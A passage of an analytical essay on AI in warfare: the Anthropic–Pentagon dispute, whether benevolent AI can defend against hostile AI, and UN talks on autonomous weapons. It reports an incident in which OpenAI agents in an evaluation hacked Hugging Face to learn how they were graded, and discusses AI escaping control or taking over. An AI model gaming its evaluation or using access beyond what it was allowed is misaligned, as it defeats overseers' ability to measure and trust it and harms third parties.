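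OpenAI's deal is better evidence of substitution because of its timing. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) reports that Sam Altman announced it late on 27 February, hours after the government cut off Anthropic. But OpenAI did not simply accept what Anthropic had refused. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company says it has three "red lines":

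- no mass surveillance of people in the United States
- no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons
- no automated high-stakes decisions, such as scoring citizens' behaviour

Its contract still allows "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational needs and established safety protocols. It relies much more on existing law than Anthropic's terms did, and the law places few limits on autonomous weapons. In a memo to his staff that leaked to the press, Amodei called the contract's protections "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer, but he had raised the same worry about relying on the law throughout the negotiations.

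The technical limits may restrain the Pentagon more than the contract does. OpenAI says it will run the models only on cloud servers, with its own safety software, and will not put them on devices in the field, where they might control lethal weapons. A drone that has lost its radio link couldn't use such a model. But a model on a cloud server could still help write a drone's targeting software or suggest targets to an officer.

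OpenAI also says it can independently verify that nobody crosses the red lines by running and updating classifiers. Anthropic could not do this with Claude because it could not see the Pentagon's requests and had only written limits on military use. The Pentagon therefore gave OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic had, while accusing Anthropic of wanting too much control. This makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon objected only to supplier control. The "all lawful purposes" wording seems to have mattered a great deal, and OpenAI's friendlier manner probably did too.

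A developer can also reverse its refusal. In 2018, after staff protests, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and pledged not to build AI for weapons. Other companies continued the work, and Google dropped the pledge in February 2025.

### What the refusal changed

There is no public evidence that Anthropic's refusal prevented or delayed an autonomous weapon. The software for a simple attack drone is cheap, and a small drone couldn't run a model as large as Claude. A refusal that delayed a weapon by six months would prevent only a twentieth of its use over ten years. The delay might still save lives, particularly if testers used it to find a fault.

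The refusal didn't keep Claude out of war either. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and, according to a Washington Post report cited by The Week, was still using it in March to support the bombing of Iran, a use that Anthropic's limits did not forbid. Lin's order also describes news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was starting to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

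The damage to Anthropic was serious but survivable. The company estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers wrote to ask what the designation meant for them. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic still went public in November. Lin cautioned against reading too much into its growth after March, because her injunction had by then blocked much of the damage. A drone start-up with one military customer would probably not have lasted long enough to win in court.

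The government also narrowed its measures when it had to defend them. Hegseth had announced a ban on all commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic. The letter Anthropic received days later was narrower, and Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as covering only Claude's direct use in Pentagon contracts. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers went further in California, conceding that the designation there would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. This exception is strange if the government fears that Anthropic will sabotage such systems.

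In July 2026, a congressional defence bill contained language that would bar the government from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Such a law would make it safer for American suppliers to refuse terms, but it would not require the Pentagon to accept their limits.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling has made refusing riskier for now. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review think the government could designate companies as supply-chain risks for ordinary product features. On this reading, a software provider that can cut off customers who don't pay could qualify because it can deny the government access. Courts may never go that far, but a company deciding whether to refuse must now consider the possibility. Unless the full court or Congress intervenes, Anthropic's stand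 may leave companies that refuse later worse off than if it had quietly let the contract go.

### Value alignment for a legitimate customer

The dispute shows why even a lawful, elected government may not want a value-aligned machine, since the machine might refuse the government's orders. A principled refusal looks much like a malfunction to the officer who gave the order, because the system fails to engage in both cases.

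A robot that refused to massacre the captured villagers would still comply with the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" formula, because the massacre would be a war crime. The law-following AI that O'Keefe and colleagues propose should therefore, in principle, suit the Pentagon very well. But the Pentagon wants people to judge what is lawful and machines to carry out their decisions. A law-following AI would have to judge orders itself, sometimes in seconds and with poor information, and it would sometimes refuse a lawful one. Katsas's worry about dependability applies to it as much as to Claude.

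Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a company can be manipulating its product even if it announces its restrictions and acts from good motives, so openness doesn't remove the legal risk. But the ruling concerns what the Pentagon may exclude from its supply chain, and does not prohibit anyone from building a model that refuses.

Such limits may be better set by legislation. If Congress prohibited weapons that choose human targets, a machine that declined to choose one would be obeying elected authority, and the Pentagon would lose its strongest argument. The machine might still refuse at the wrong moment, so the engineering problem would remain. Congress would also have to want the limit, and a supplier's refusal matters most when the legislature does not.

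### What one case can't settle

Anthropic refused under unusually favourable conditions. It had a model that Hegseth himself praised for its "exquisite capabilities", many customers outside the military, and access to courts that could rule against the president. It refused only two uses, and the Pentagon said it planned neither. A company that refused all military work, or a single use that an army urgently wanted, might have faced much stronger pressure and received less public sympathy.

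In other respects the setting was unfavourable. The Pentagon could turn to several other suppliers with models nearly as good, whereas the only maker of a component might delay a weapon for years by refusing to supply it. The quarrel was also personal and partisan, and another administration might have cancelled the contract without blacklisting the company. Nobody can observe what the Pentagon would have done with an unrestricted Claude, so any estimate of how the refusal affected weapons is a guess, even in this case.

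The case is least informative about the actors Hinton had in mind. A dictator can imprison an executive who refuses, or have his own engineers train the model. A militia can download an open-weight model, and the developer cannot refuse. Anthropic's two limits applied only to customers who had agreed to its terms.

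## Whether aligned systems can hold off hostile ones

Some malicious developers will get capable AI whatever careful companies do, and Hinton has proposed using better AI to defend against theirs. At the AI for Good conference in July 2025, he said he wanted international institutes to study how to train AIs to be benevolent and how to make sure that the most powerful ones are. His reason, according to Digital Watch's transcript, was that when bad actors train malevolent AIs, the benevolent ones can "keep control of them because we won't be able to".

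If aligned systems could hold off hostile ones, alignment research could protect people from developers who never use it. The commander in the village example would ignore every method for making robots decent, but someone else's decent robots might still stop him.

Yann LeCun has a more confident version of the same idea. In January 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told TIME that the good guys need to stay ahead, "and then it's my good AI against your bad AI". The interviewer asked what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate gave an AI that goal. LeCun replied that there would be "smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as there are police and armies. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if everyone could download powerful AI. LeCun answered that American police keep a legal monopoly on force although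 many people own very powerful weapons, and the interviewer questioned whether that was going well.

LeCun wants developers to publish their models as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and the bad guys always trail behind. This plan has a flaw, because a malicious developer can download a published model the day it comes out. Open release might still favour defenders if there are many more of them, but it can't give them a better model than attackers have.

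LeCun had suggested another idea eight years earlier, in a Facebook post that he labelled "not being really serious". *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the post. LeCun wrote that if someone built a malevolent general AI, people could build a narrow one whose only purpose was to destroy it. Given equal computing power, he argued, the narrow AI would win, because the malevolent one would have to spend some of its power on taking over the world. The reasoning has some force, since specialists often beat generalists, but it favours the attacker when the hostile system is the specialist. A robot soldier only has to kill, while its opponents have to protect people and keep power stations and hospitals running.

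### What the defenders would need

For Hinton's proposal to work, the defenders need four things:

1. **A lead in capability.** Their systems have to be better than the hostile ones at whatever the attack involves, such as hacking or steering drones.
2. **Enough resources.** A brilliant system can't shoot down drones without interceptors, or vaccinate people without factories.
3. **Permission to act.** Somebody with the authority to do so has to let the system into a network, or send it across a border.
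4. **An attack that they can stop.** Against some attacks, even a much better system may arrive too late.

A lead of about half a year is too short for some defences, such as rebuilding a power grid. In some fields, a lead in capability may also stop mattering. Pilz and colleagues point out that when a technology nears its performance ceiling, defenders have little or no performance advantage. The outcome then depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence.

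Hinton's argument also depends on the most powerful systems being benevolent, and events in 2026 give reason to doubt that they will be. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model months behind the frontier. The attack came from a leading developer's systems, which counts against assuming that the leader's AI will be benevolent, but the incident also suggests that a defender can manage without the best model.

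### Why hostile systems might win anyway

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considered in 2022 what it would take to defend the world against AIs that had escaped human control. He raised three objections to relying on well-behaved AIs:

- Destroying things may be easier than protecting them.
- Careful systems accept limits that hostile ones ignore.
- Defenders need consent from many people.

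Destroying something can be easier than protecting it. A bridge, for example, takes years to build and seconds to blow up. The means of destruction may also exist already. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, considers the world's nuclear weapons the biggest risk. A hostile system would only have to get somebody to launch them.

The limits on careful systems are partly legal. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) explains that an AI that serves its owner's intentions generally has to obey the law, because its owner is liable for what it does. A hostile AI, however, can copy itself onto hacked servers and hire people with stolen money. The defending AI's powers depend on who runs it. A private security company may have few legal options outside its clients' own servers. The police can act only inside their own country and only after somebody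 breaks the law. An army or a secret service can operate abroad, but might start a war by doing so. If the commander's army controls the territory around the village, an AI working for another country's police can't legally act against his robots.

Governments could give defensive AI more freedom to act, but limits on that freedom also protect people from its mistakes. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* (2026) recounts a report that armed US troops nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's inaccurate output. The military called off the operation at the last second. A defensive system with standing permission to act might have gone ahead before anyone could stop it.

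The need for consent slows defenders even when nobody opposes them. Suppose an AI finds a way to protect every hospital in a country from a certain attack. Each hospital still has to approve the change, test it and find a quiet time to install it. If 990 of 1,000 hospitals agree, the other ten remain exposed, and an attacker can look for them.

Defenders also have advantages. Far more people want to prevent a massacre than to commit one. otto.barten and Martin note that defenders may have legal access to money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. Leading developers can also give defenders new models before anyone else.

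Outnumbering the attacker helps more when defenders can share their work. Suppose they have 100 times the attacker's computing power but must protect 1,000 targets separately. Each target gets a tenth of what the attacker can concentrate on any one of them. But if all 1,000 targets run the same software, the defenders can put everything into securing that one program, and a single fix protects every target. So the proposal looks better for software than for villages, since each village needs its own defences.

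In a comment on the post by otto.barten and Martin, Herd argues that defences like these might delay AI of roughly human ability by months or years, but would not hold against a superintelligence that could plan and invent far better than people. Otto.barten and Martin consider the balance between attack and defence uncertain, and conclude that the world may face an existential threat "even if alignment would technically be solved".

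### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel what an attacker spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, express it as a ratio:

R(D) = D / A

Here D is the defender's spending and A is the least an attacker must spend to expect a given degree of success. A higher R means an easier attack. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, R is one third.

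Older definitions often treated this ratio, R, as fixed, so that if an attacker needed $3 million to beat a defender's $1 million, it would need $6 million to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that R can change with the amount spent. If the attacker instead needed $10 million to beat $2 million, R would fall from one third to one fifth, and doubling the defender's budget would more than double the cost of an attack.

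Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a border wall. A wall along half the border is nearly useless, because the attacker goes round it. Doubling the spending closes the gap and makes the defence much more than twice as effective. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line but did not extend the line along the Belgian border, and cost was a significant reason. Germany's plan of attack exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have had a notably better chance if both countries had spent twice as much.

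Simple models of invasions and cyberattacks show the same pattern. When both sides spend little, increasing both budgets helps the attacker, who finds more places the defender hasn't covered. Once spending is high enough, further increases help the defender, who eventually covers everything. Progress in AI and robotics works like extra spending because it lets both sides field more machines and find more software flaws.

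This is encouraging only if defenders can afford to reach the later stage. Before then, there may be a period in which every improvement in AI makes attacks easier, and the models can't predict how long it would last. The later stage would also not help a defender who stays poor while the attacker's spending grows.

### Drones and missiles

Egan reports in *Godfather of AI* that Hinton gave a familiar reason for pessimism about defence at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. Even if the defender has more resources, Hinton said, "the attacker only needs to be successful once", while the defender has to succeed every time.

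Ukraine's air defence illustrates how hard it is to stop every attack. Kramer, in *Enter the killer robots*, reported in May 2026 that a strategy devised by Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, aimed to intercept at least 95 per cent of incoming Russian drones and missiles. Suppose Russia sends 100, and Ukraine has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. On average five would get through, and the chance of stopping all 100 would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Even at 99 per cent, that chance would be only about 37 per cent. Ukraine would need a rate of about 99.3 per cent to have an even chance of stopping all 100.

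By Hinton's standard, a defence that meets Fedorov's target fails in almost every large Russian raid. Yet stopping 95 out of 100 small drones would save many lives, because five do far less damage than 100. If the weapons were nuclear, five could destroy several cities. Hinton's claim about the defender is therefore nearly right for nuclear attacks but too pessimistic for small drones.

The 95 per cent is Ukraine's goal, not its actual interception rate. It also combines drones and missiles, although many missiles are faster and harder to hit. In a raid of 90 drones and ten missiles, Ukraine could meet the target by stopping every drone and only half the missiles, and the other five missiles might do most of the damage.

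An attacker can respond to a good defence by sending more drones. If Russia doubled the raid to 200 and Ukraine still intercepted 95 per cent, ten would get through. To keep the number at five, Ukraine would have to intercept 97.5 per cent. Its rate may well fall, though, because it could run out of interceptors. If it has 100 near a city and 150 drones arrive, at least 50 get through however well an AI aims, unless something other than an interceptor stops them.

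Multiple layers of defence help a great deal, provided they fail independently. Two layers that each stop 95 per cent of weapons would let through only one in 400, and the chance of stopping all 100 weapons would rise to about 78 per cent. But bad weather or a new kind of jamming could weaken both layers at once.

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the conditions under which higher spending eventually favours the defender, but they think defence against drone swarms might. A defender could in principle surround a town with enough cheap interceptors to leave no gap. Some of the most useful defences involve no AI. In March 2026, Ukrainian soldiers were hanging nets over a road between Izium and Sloviansk to keep drones out. Nets protect only the stretch of road beneath them, so attackers look for gaps in this defence too.

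A better AI would help Ukraine most by making interceptors more accurate and by assigning them so that two don't chase the same drone. It could not make up for a shortage of interceptors. It also wouldn't have to be benevolent in Hinton's sense, because shooting down drones depends much more on accuracy than on values.

### Software flaws and who fixes them

Many cyberattacks use a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something its owners never intended. AI can help both attackers and defenders find these flaws. Attackers want to use a flaw before defenders install a patch that fixes it.

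A simple example shows the pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds the same share of them, x. The defender patches every flaw he finds before anyone can use it. The attacker is left with the flaws that he found and the defender missed, on average 100x(1 − x):

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that he has at least one |
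|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | About 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | About 0.1 | 10% |

Better AI on both sides helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. But the defender has to patch almost every flaw before the attacker is likely to have none left to use. Early access to better AI helps the defender. If the defender has patched 99 per cent of the flaws when the attacker has found only half, the chance that the attacker has a usable one is 39 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the attacker has also found 99 per cent.

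In practice, defenders don't patch every flaw they find. Big Technology reports that cybersecurity workers called October 2026 "Black October" because AI was uncovering flaws faster than many of them could patch. People still had to test and install the fixes. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, as the Firefox research showed.

Attackers have already used AI on a large scale. According to Big Technology, one group used models from Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot AI to attack more than 400 financial targets in Latin America, and obtained passwords. A 26-year-old allegedly broke into several South Korean banks with a Chinese open-source tool and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of these attacks brought down a major institution. This suggests defences are holding for now, though an unknown number of attacks may have gone unnoticed.

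Organisations with few specialists are in the worst position. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the hope that defenders will eventually have the advantage assumes that companies will invest in defence. If only the attacker invests, the attacker gains the advantage. A bank may patch its software within hours while a small clinic takes months, and a better AI at the bank does not help the clinic. But if both use the same hosted software, its maker can patch it once for everyone.

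Defenders can also gain time by slowing attackers down. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) compares how fast defenders detect an intruder with how fast the intruder gets past each defence. Small changes in the ratio of these two speeds can offset enormous changes in the number of attacks. Suppose an intruder must pass ten independent defences. If each defence stops half the attempts that reach it, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. Raising that share to two-thirds cuts successes to one in 59,049, so the defender could face about 58 times as many attempts at the same risk.

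A company can improve the ratio with some simple measures, such as requiring a person to approve risky actions, limiting how fast anyone can copy data, or locking accounts after several wrong passwords. These work against a very fast AI because they take away its speed advantage. They also annoy honest users, and an attacker can get past the approval requirement by persuading the person in charge.

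### Engineered disease

Biology may be the worst field for Hinton's proposal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biosecurity currently favours offence and that AI may increase that advantage. Work on defence can also help attackers, since a model that predicts how a virus might escape a vaccine could help someone design one that does. Writing about proteins, Pilz and colleagues argue that even a very capable model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

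A lead in AI does not remove the slow steps in getting a cure to patients. Suppose a benevolent AI designed a perfect vaccine on the first day of an outbreak. People would still have to test it, make billions of doses and deliver them. If infections doubled every week, they would grow about a thousandfold during a ten-week delay.

Attackers face slow steps too. A person who wants to release a virus needs a laboratory, materials and some skill, and defenders can intervene at each point. In Geneva, Hinton himself suggested that companies that make custom genetic material or chemicals should check carefully that a customer's sequence isn't dangerous. This would work even if the customer had designed the sequence with the best AI in the world, provided the check recognised it as dangerous and he couldn't find a company that didn't check.

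*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) divides biological defence into prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. Attribution, or working out who was responsible, can deter an attacker who expects retaliation. It would do little to deter someone willing to die in the attack, so the other defences matter more against terrorists than against states. If infections double every week, detecting an outbreak three weeks sooner would mean starting the response with an eighth as many infections.

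### Limiting the damage

Some researchers would shift effort from beating hostile systems to surviving them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a broad set of defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one. They say the most neglected is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and that it must become central.

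The case for resilience starts from the expectation that highly capable models will stay widely available. If they do, neither aligning careful companies' models nor keeping models away from everyone else can be enough. Resilience helps regardless of who built the hostile system or why. A hospital that can run on paper for a week can better withstand an attack by a gang, an enemy state or a runaway AI agent, as well as an ordinary power cut. To prepare this way, it doesn't need the most powerful AI or permission to enter anyone else's network.

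Kapoor and colleagues also expect institutions, more than AI capabilities, to set the pace of change. For example, if slow clinical trials are what delays new drugs, the next task is to find out whether trials can safely go faster. They are writing about ordinary medicine, but the point applies equally to vaccines against an engineered virus, where faster trials might save more lives than a more capable model.

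The main difficulty is getting anyone to pay for preparation. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* cites a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The report estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them. Even after COVID-19, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed, apparently because voters reward disaster relief more than preparation.

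Private markets are unlikely to provide enough protection against cyberattacks. AI as Normal Technology quotes the insurance market Lloyd's as warning that losses could "greatly exceed what the insurance market is able to absorb". In 2022 Lloyd's declined to cover severe state-backed attacks. A company that can't insure against such an attack has more reason to prepare for one, but it may not spend enough to protect everyone who depends on it.

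This record weakens the case for relying on resilience, since a cheap measure that governments neglected for years may stay neglected. It does support spending more on resilience. Resilience also helps less when an attack kills people, because backups can restore a hospital's records but cannot bring back patients who died.

### When the defender becomes the threat

Hinton hopes that benevolent AIs will keep control of every malevolent one. To do this, they would need to find the malevolent AIs, including those in secret military laboratories, and be able to disable them without their owners' consent. Systems that could do this to a dictator's AI could also do it to anyone else's.

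Herd takes this reasoning further in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*. He hopes that whoever first controls a very capable AI will declare a worldwide moratorium on building others, share the benefits, and use the AI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. They would then work out how to give an AI good values of its own and hand over control to it, before "some sociopath(s)" took power and made a permanent dystopia. The plan addresses the danger from malicious developers more completely than the other defences do. But until the handover, everyone else's safety would depend on a few people and their successors, who would hold the near-monopoly that Simon Friederich warned about.

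Other governments may not wait to see whether those people are decent. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a long-standing argument by the political scientist Robert Jervis that states feel more threatened, and are more inclined to attack first, when attacking is easier than defending. A rival government would see an AI that can disable any other AI as a weapon, whatever its makers call it. China and the United States would each have reason to fear such an AI built by the other, even if it were perfectly aligned with the wishes of the country that built it.

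Hinton's wish for international institutes may partly address this problem, since a system that several rivals built together would be less likely to serve only one of them. Narrower defences are safer still. An interceptor that can only hit drones over its own city, or a program that can only patch the software it is installed on, gives its owner little power over anyone else. But such defences leave the malicious developer free to try again.

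### Which attacks a better AI could stop

It may be a mistake to ask whether AI favours attackers or defenders in general. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that even within cybersecurity people use the phrase for several different things, including the cost of attacking, the extent of the damage and the temptation to strike. It argues that a single verdict would be of little use, because the aim is to help defenders in either case. The prospects for Hinton's proposal differ even more between kinds of attack:

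| Attack | What one success could do | How much a lead in AI would help the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones | Kill people near the target | Moderately, if there are enough interceptors |
| Nuclear missiles | Destroy a city | Little, because almost any failure is a catastrophe |
| Cyberattacks | Usually steal data or stop a service | A great deal, for those who install the fixes |
| Engineered disease | Spread around the world | Somewhat, but testing and manufacture take time |
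| A hostile superintelligence | End human control for good | Perhaps decisively, if the defending AI is truly benevolent and stays ahead |
| A massacre by an army that already holds the area | Kill everyone there | Very little without an outside force |

The argument for building benevolent AI to control malevolent AI is therefore strongest for superintelligence, which Hinton was discussing in Geneva. People could hardly outthink a hostile superintelligence themselves, so they would need an AI that could. A mistake about the defending AI's alignment would also be hardest to correct if that AI were superintelligent.

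The robot soldiers he spoke of in 2023 are a different problem. In the village, the commander's machines have already won the battle and there is nothing left to intercept. A benevolent AI in another country might have warned the villagers in time to leave, and it might help identify the commander afterwards. To stop the killing, a government would have to send forces into territory the commander's army controls, and it might decide that saving the village did not justify a war.

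## Whether states can agree on limits

Governments could try to agree not to build or use robot soldiers. Hinton expects states to cooperate against an AI takeover, and Brown quotes him as saying, "We're all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat." Governments don't share that interest in stopping robot soldiers, because these weapons can help one side defeat another.

### Shared and opposed interests

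Suppose two states each decide whether to hold back a technology or go ahead with it. The invented numbers below show what each outcome is worth to the first state and then to the second:

| What the states do | AI that might escape control | Robot soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the first goes ahead | 1, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Only the second goes ahead | 0, 1 | 0, 4 |
| Both go ahead | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

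If the technology is AI that might escape control, a state that goes ahead alone gets only 1, because the AI could turn on its makers. It would get 3 if both states held back. Each state therefore prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. The main obstacle to cooperation is mistrust, because a state that expects the other to go ahead will go ahead too, to get 1 instead of 0.

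A state that builds robot soldiers while its rival holds back gets a payoff of 4, because it could win a war, and the rival gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both build, each gets 1. Each state therefore does better by building, whatever its rival does. Both build and get 1, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The two problems differ only in what a state gains by going ahead alone, and that depends on what its leaders believe. A government that trusts its own AI to stay under control may expect a payoff of 4 from going ahead alone with superintelligence too, which makes the first problem a prisoner's dilemma as well. This is one reason developers in the race model cut safety even though they all fear a disaster.

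Rival states can agree on limits when both clearly see the danger. Neither the United States nor China would gain from a machine starting a nuclear war by mistake, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### What the Geneva conference decided

Countries have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Their latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026.

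The members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on these weapons. The experts will also recommend what legal form it should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference did not decide this, so the result in 2028 could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that members settled on "develop" instead.

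This is still a step forward, because the experts' previous task was only to propose elements that an instrument might contain. On 4 September they agreed on those elements, including a description of lethal autonomous weapons and a requirement for control and human judgement. But they dropped a good deal to reach consensus. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil regretted that the text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, the American and Russian delegations also removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

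Russia is the firmest opponent of new rules. It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for extra restrictions, that existing law fully covers these weapons, and that each state should decide how people control them. On the first day of the November conference, it blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers such as the European Union take part, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

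The United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument. Its position at the UN General Assembly has hardened. It was not among the three countries that voted against a resolution on these weapons in December 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). In October 2026 the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea were the only states to oppose a resolution calling for negotiations, while 163 voted in favour. The newer resolution asked for more, which may explain part of the change. Diplomats in Geneva said the Americans, unlike the Russians, had looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of a Guardian report.

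China abstained in October. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described its position to the news agency AFP as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In 2021 China supported a ban on using autonomous weapons but not on making them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Antena 3 lists China, Ukraine and Iran among the countries that supported a new protocol in November or were open to one.

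Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 members wanted binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations. None of the seven is a leading military power. The larger European countries' position is less clear. Antena 3 reports that Britain, France and Germany opposed a binding law, but France had told the September meeting that the experts' next task could be to negotiate an instrument.

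### The case for and against a ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds argues that an algorithm should never decide who lives or dies. In Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026), she says this is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Her argument would still apply if drones could perfectly distinguish fighters from civilians. It might not convince an artillery officer, since shells also kill people whom nobody individually chose.

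A more practical argument for a ban is that these weapons would make massacres easier, because a ruler would depend less on soldiers who might refuse. A ban might keep the weapons scarce and give engineers, suppliers and officers a legal reason not to help. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) notes that the General Assembly's 2024 resolution raises other risks: an arms race, a lower threshold for war and the spread of the weapons to armed groups.

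The best argument against a ban is self-defence. A country that obeys a ban while its enemy ignores it gets the 0 in the table and may lose its independence, particularly if jamming has made its piloted drones useless. India told the September meeting that states "inhabit different security realities", and a treaty that suits New Zealand may not suit a country with a hostile army on its border. Singapore, which supports binding rules in principle, warned that a premature treaty without the leading military powers would hardly be effective.

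The ICRC's narrower ban partly meets the objection. A country under attack could still use autonomous interceptors to shoot down drones, and perhaps autonomous drones to hunt tanks. It would have to give up drones that hunt people without an operator, which would be a real loss if the enemy attacked mainly with infantry.

Ukraine's openness to a new protocol also weakens the self-defence argument, because it was Ukraine that led Hinton to reconsider his opposition to these weapons. But Ukraine risked little by supporting a treaty that Russia was almost certain to block. Ukraine also officially keeps a person involved in decisions to attack, so a ban that Russia obeyed would require little change from Ukraine. A narrow ban seems easier to defend than a complete one, provided each side can check whether the other is obeying it.

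### Why autonomy is hard to verify

Detection could make it worthwhile to keep an agreement even in a prisoner's dilemma. If the numbers in the example above are yearly gains, two states that both hold back for ten years get 30 each. A state that secretly builds robot soldiers gets 4 a year until its rival finds out, then 1 a year once both are building. If the rival finds out after one year, the cheating state gets 4 + 9 = 13. Cheating is better than holding back only if it stays hidden for at least seven years, which gives 28 + 3 = 31. War changes this calculation, because a state that wins in the first year would not face nine years of lower gains.

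Autonomy is unusually easy to hide because it may depend only on software. A drone might find a truck, show it to the pilot and wait for the pilot to press a button. A programmer could make the drone autonomous by removing the wait, without changing the camera, computer, neural network or explosive charge. Satellite photos can reveal a missile silo, but they wouldn't reveal this change to the code.

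An attack also often looks the same from outside whether a person or the weapon chose the target. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved. A drone that strikes without a radio link may have chosen its own target, but its pilot may also have marked the target before losing the link, or controlled the drone through a fibre-optic cable. Wreckage helps, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, but it may not be conclusive.

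### What each remedy would detect

Experts have proposed several ways to limit these weapons, and some of them would also help with verification. A draft from December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have had states restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. The table compares such limits with three other remedies:

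| Remedy | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on targets, time and area | Strikes on forbidden targets or outside the permitted area | Whether a person or the software chose the target |
| Records of human decisions | Strikes that nobody approved | Forged records, and approvals given without thought |
| Inspection of drones and their code | Forbidden software on the day of the visit | Software that the army loads later |
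| Export rules | Weapons and parts that cross borders | Weapons made at home, and software sent over the internet |

Limits on time and area are the easiest to check because some of them depend on hardware; a drone with a ten-minute battery can't search for targets all day. A ban on targeting people is harder to check, since a drone that attacks trucks may already recognise people in order to avoid them. An army could then make it attack people by adding one label to its list of targets. If such a drone killed a soldier, his side would know that it had attacked a person but not whether a pilot had told it to.

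Records would address this more directly. A drone could be designed to arm itself only after receiving an approval with an officer's digital signature, and to store the approval with the time and a picture of the target. An investigator could later compare the record with the strike. This kind of traceability disappeared from the experts' text in September. But the army would have to hand over the records, which it would be unlikely to do during a war, and an explosion may destroy any copy on board. Even genuine records wouldn't show whether the officer had looked at the picture before approving.

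If 1 per cent of an army's drones carried forbidden software, inspectors would need to examine only about 300 at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But an army that knew they were coming could install the permitted version before they arrived and change it back when they left. Surprise visits would reduce this problem, but armies would resist them because anyone who sees how a drone recognises its targets can learn how to fool it.

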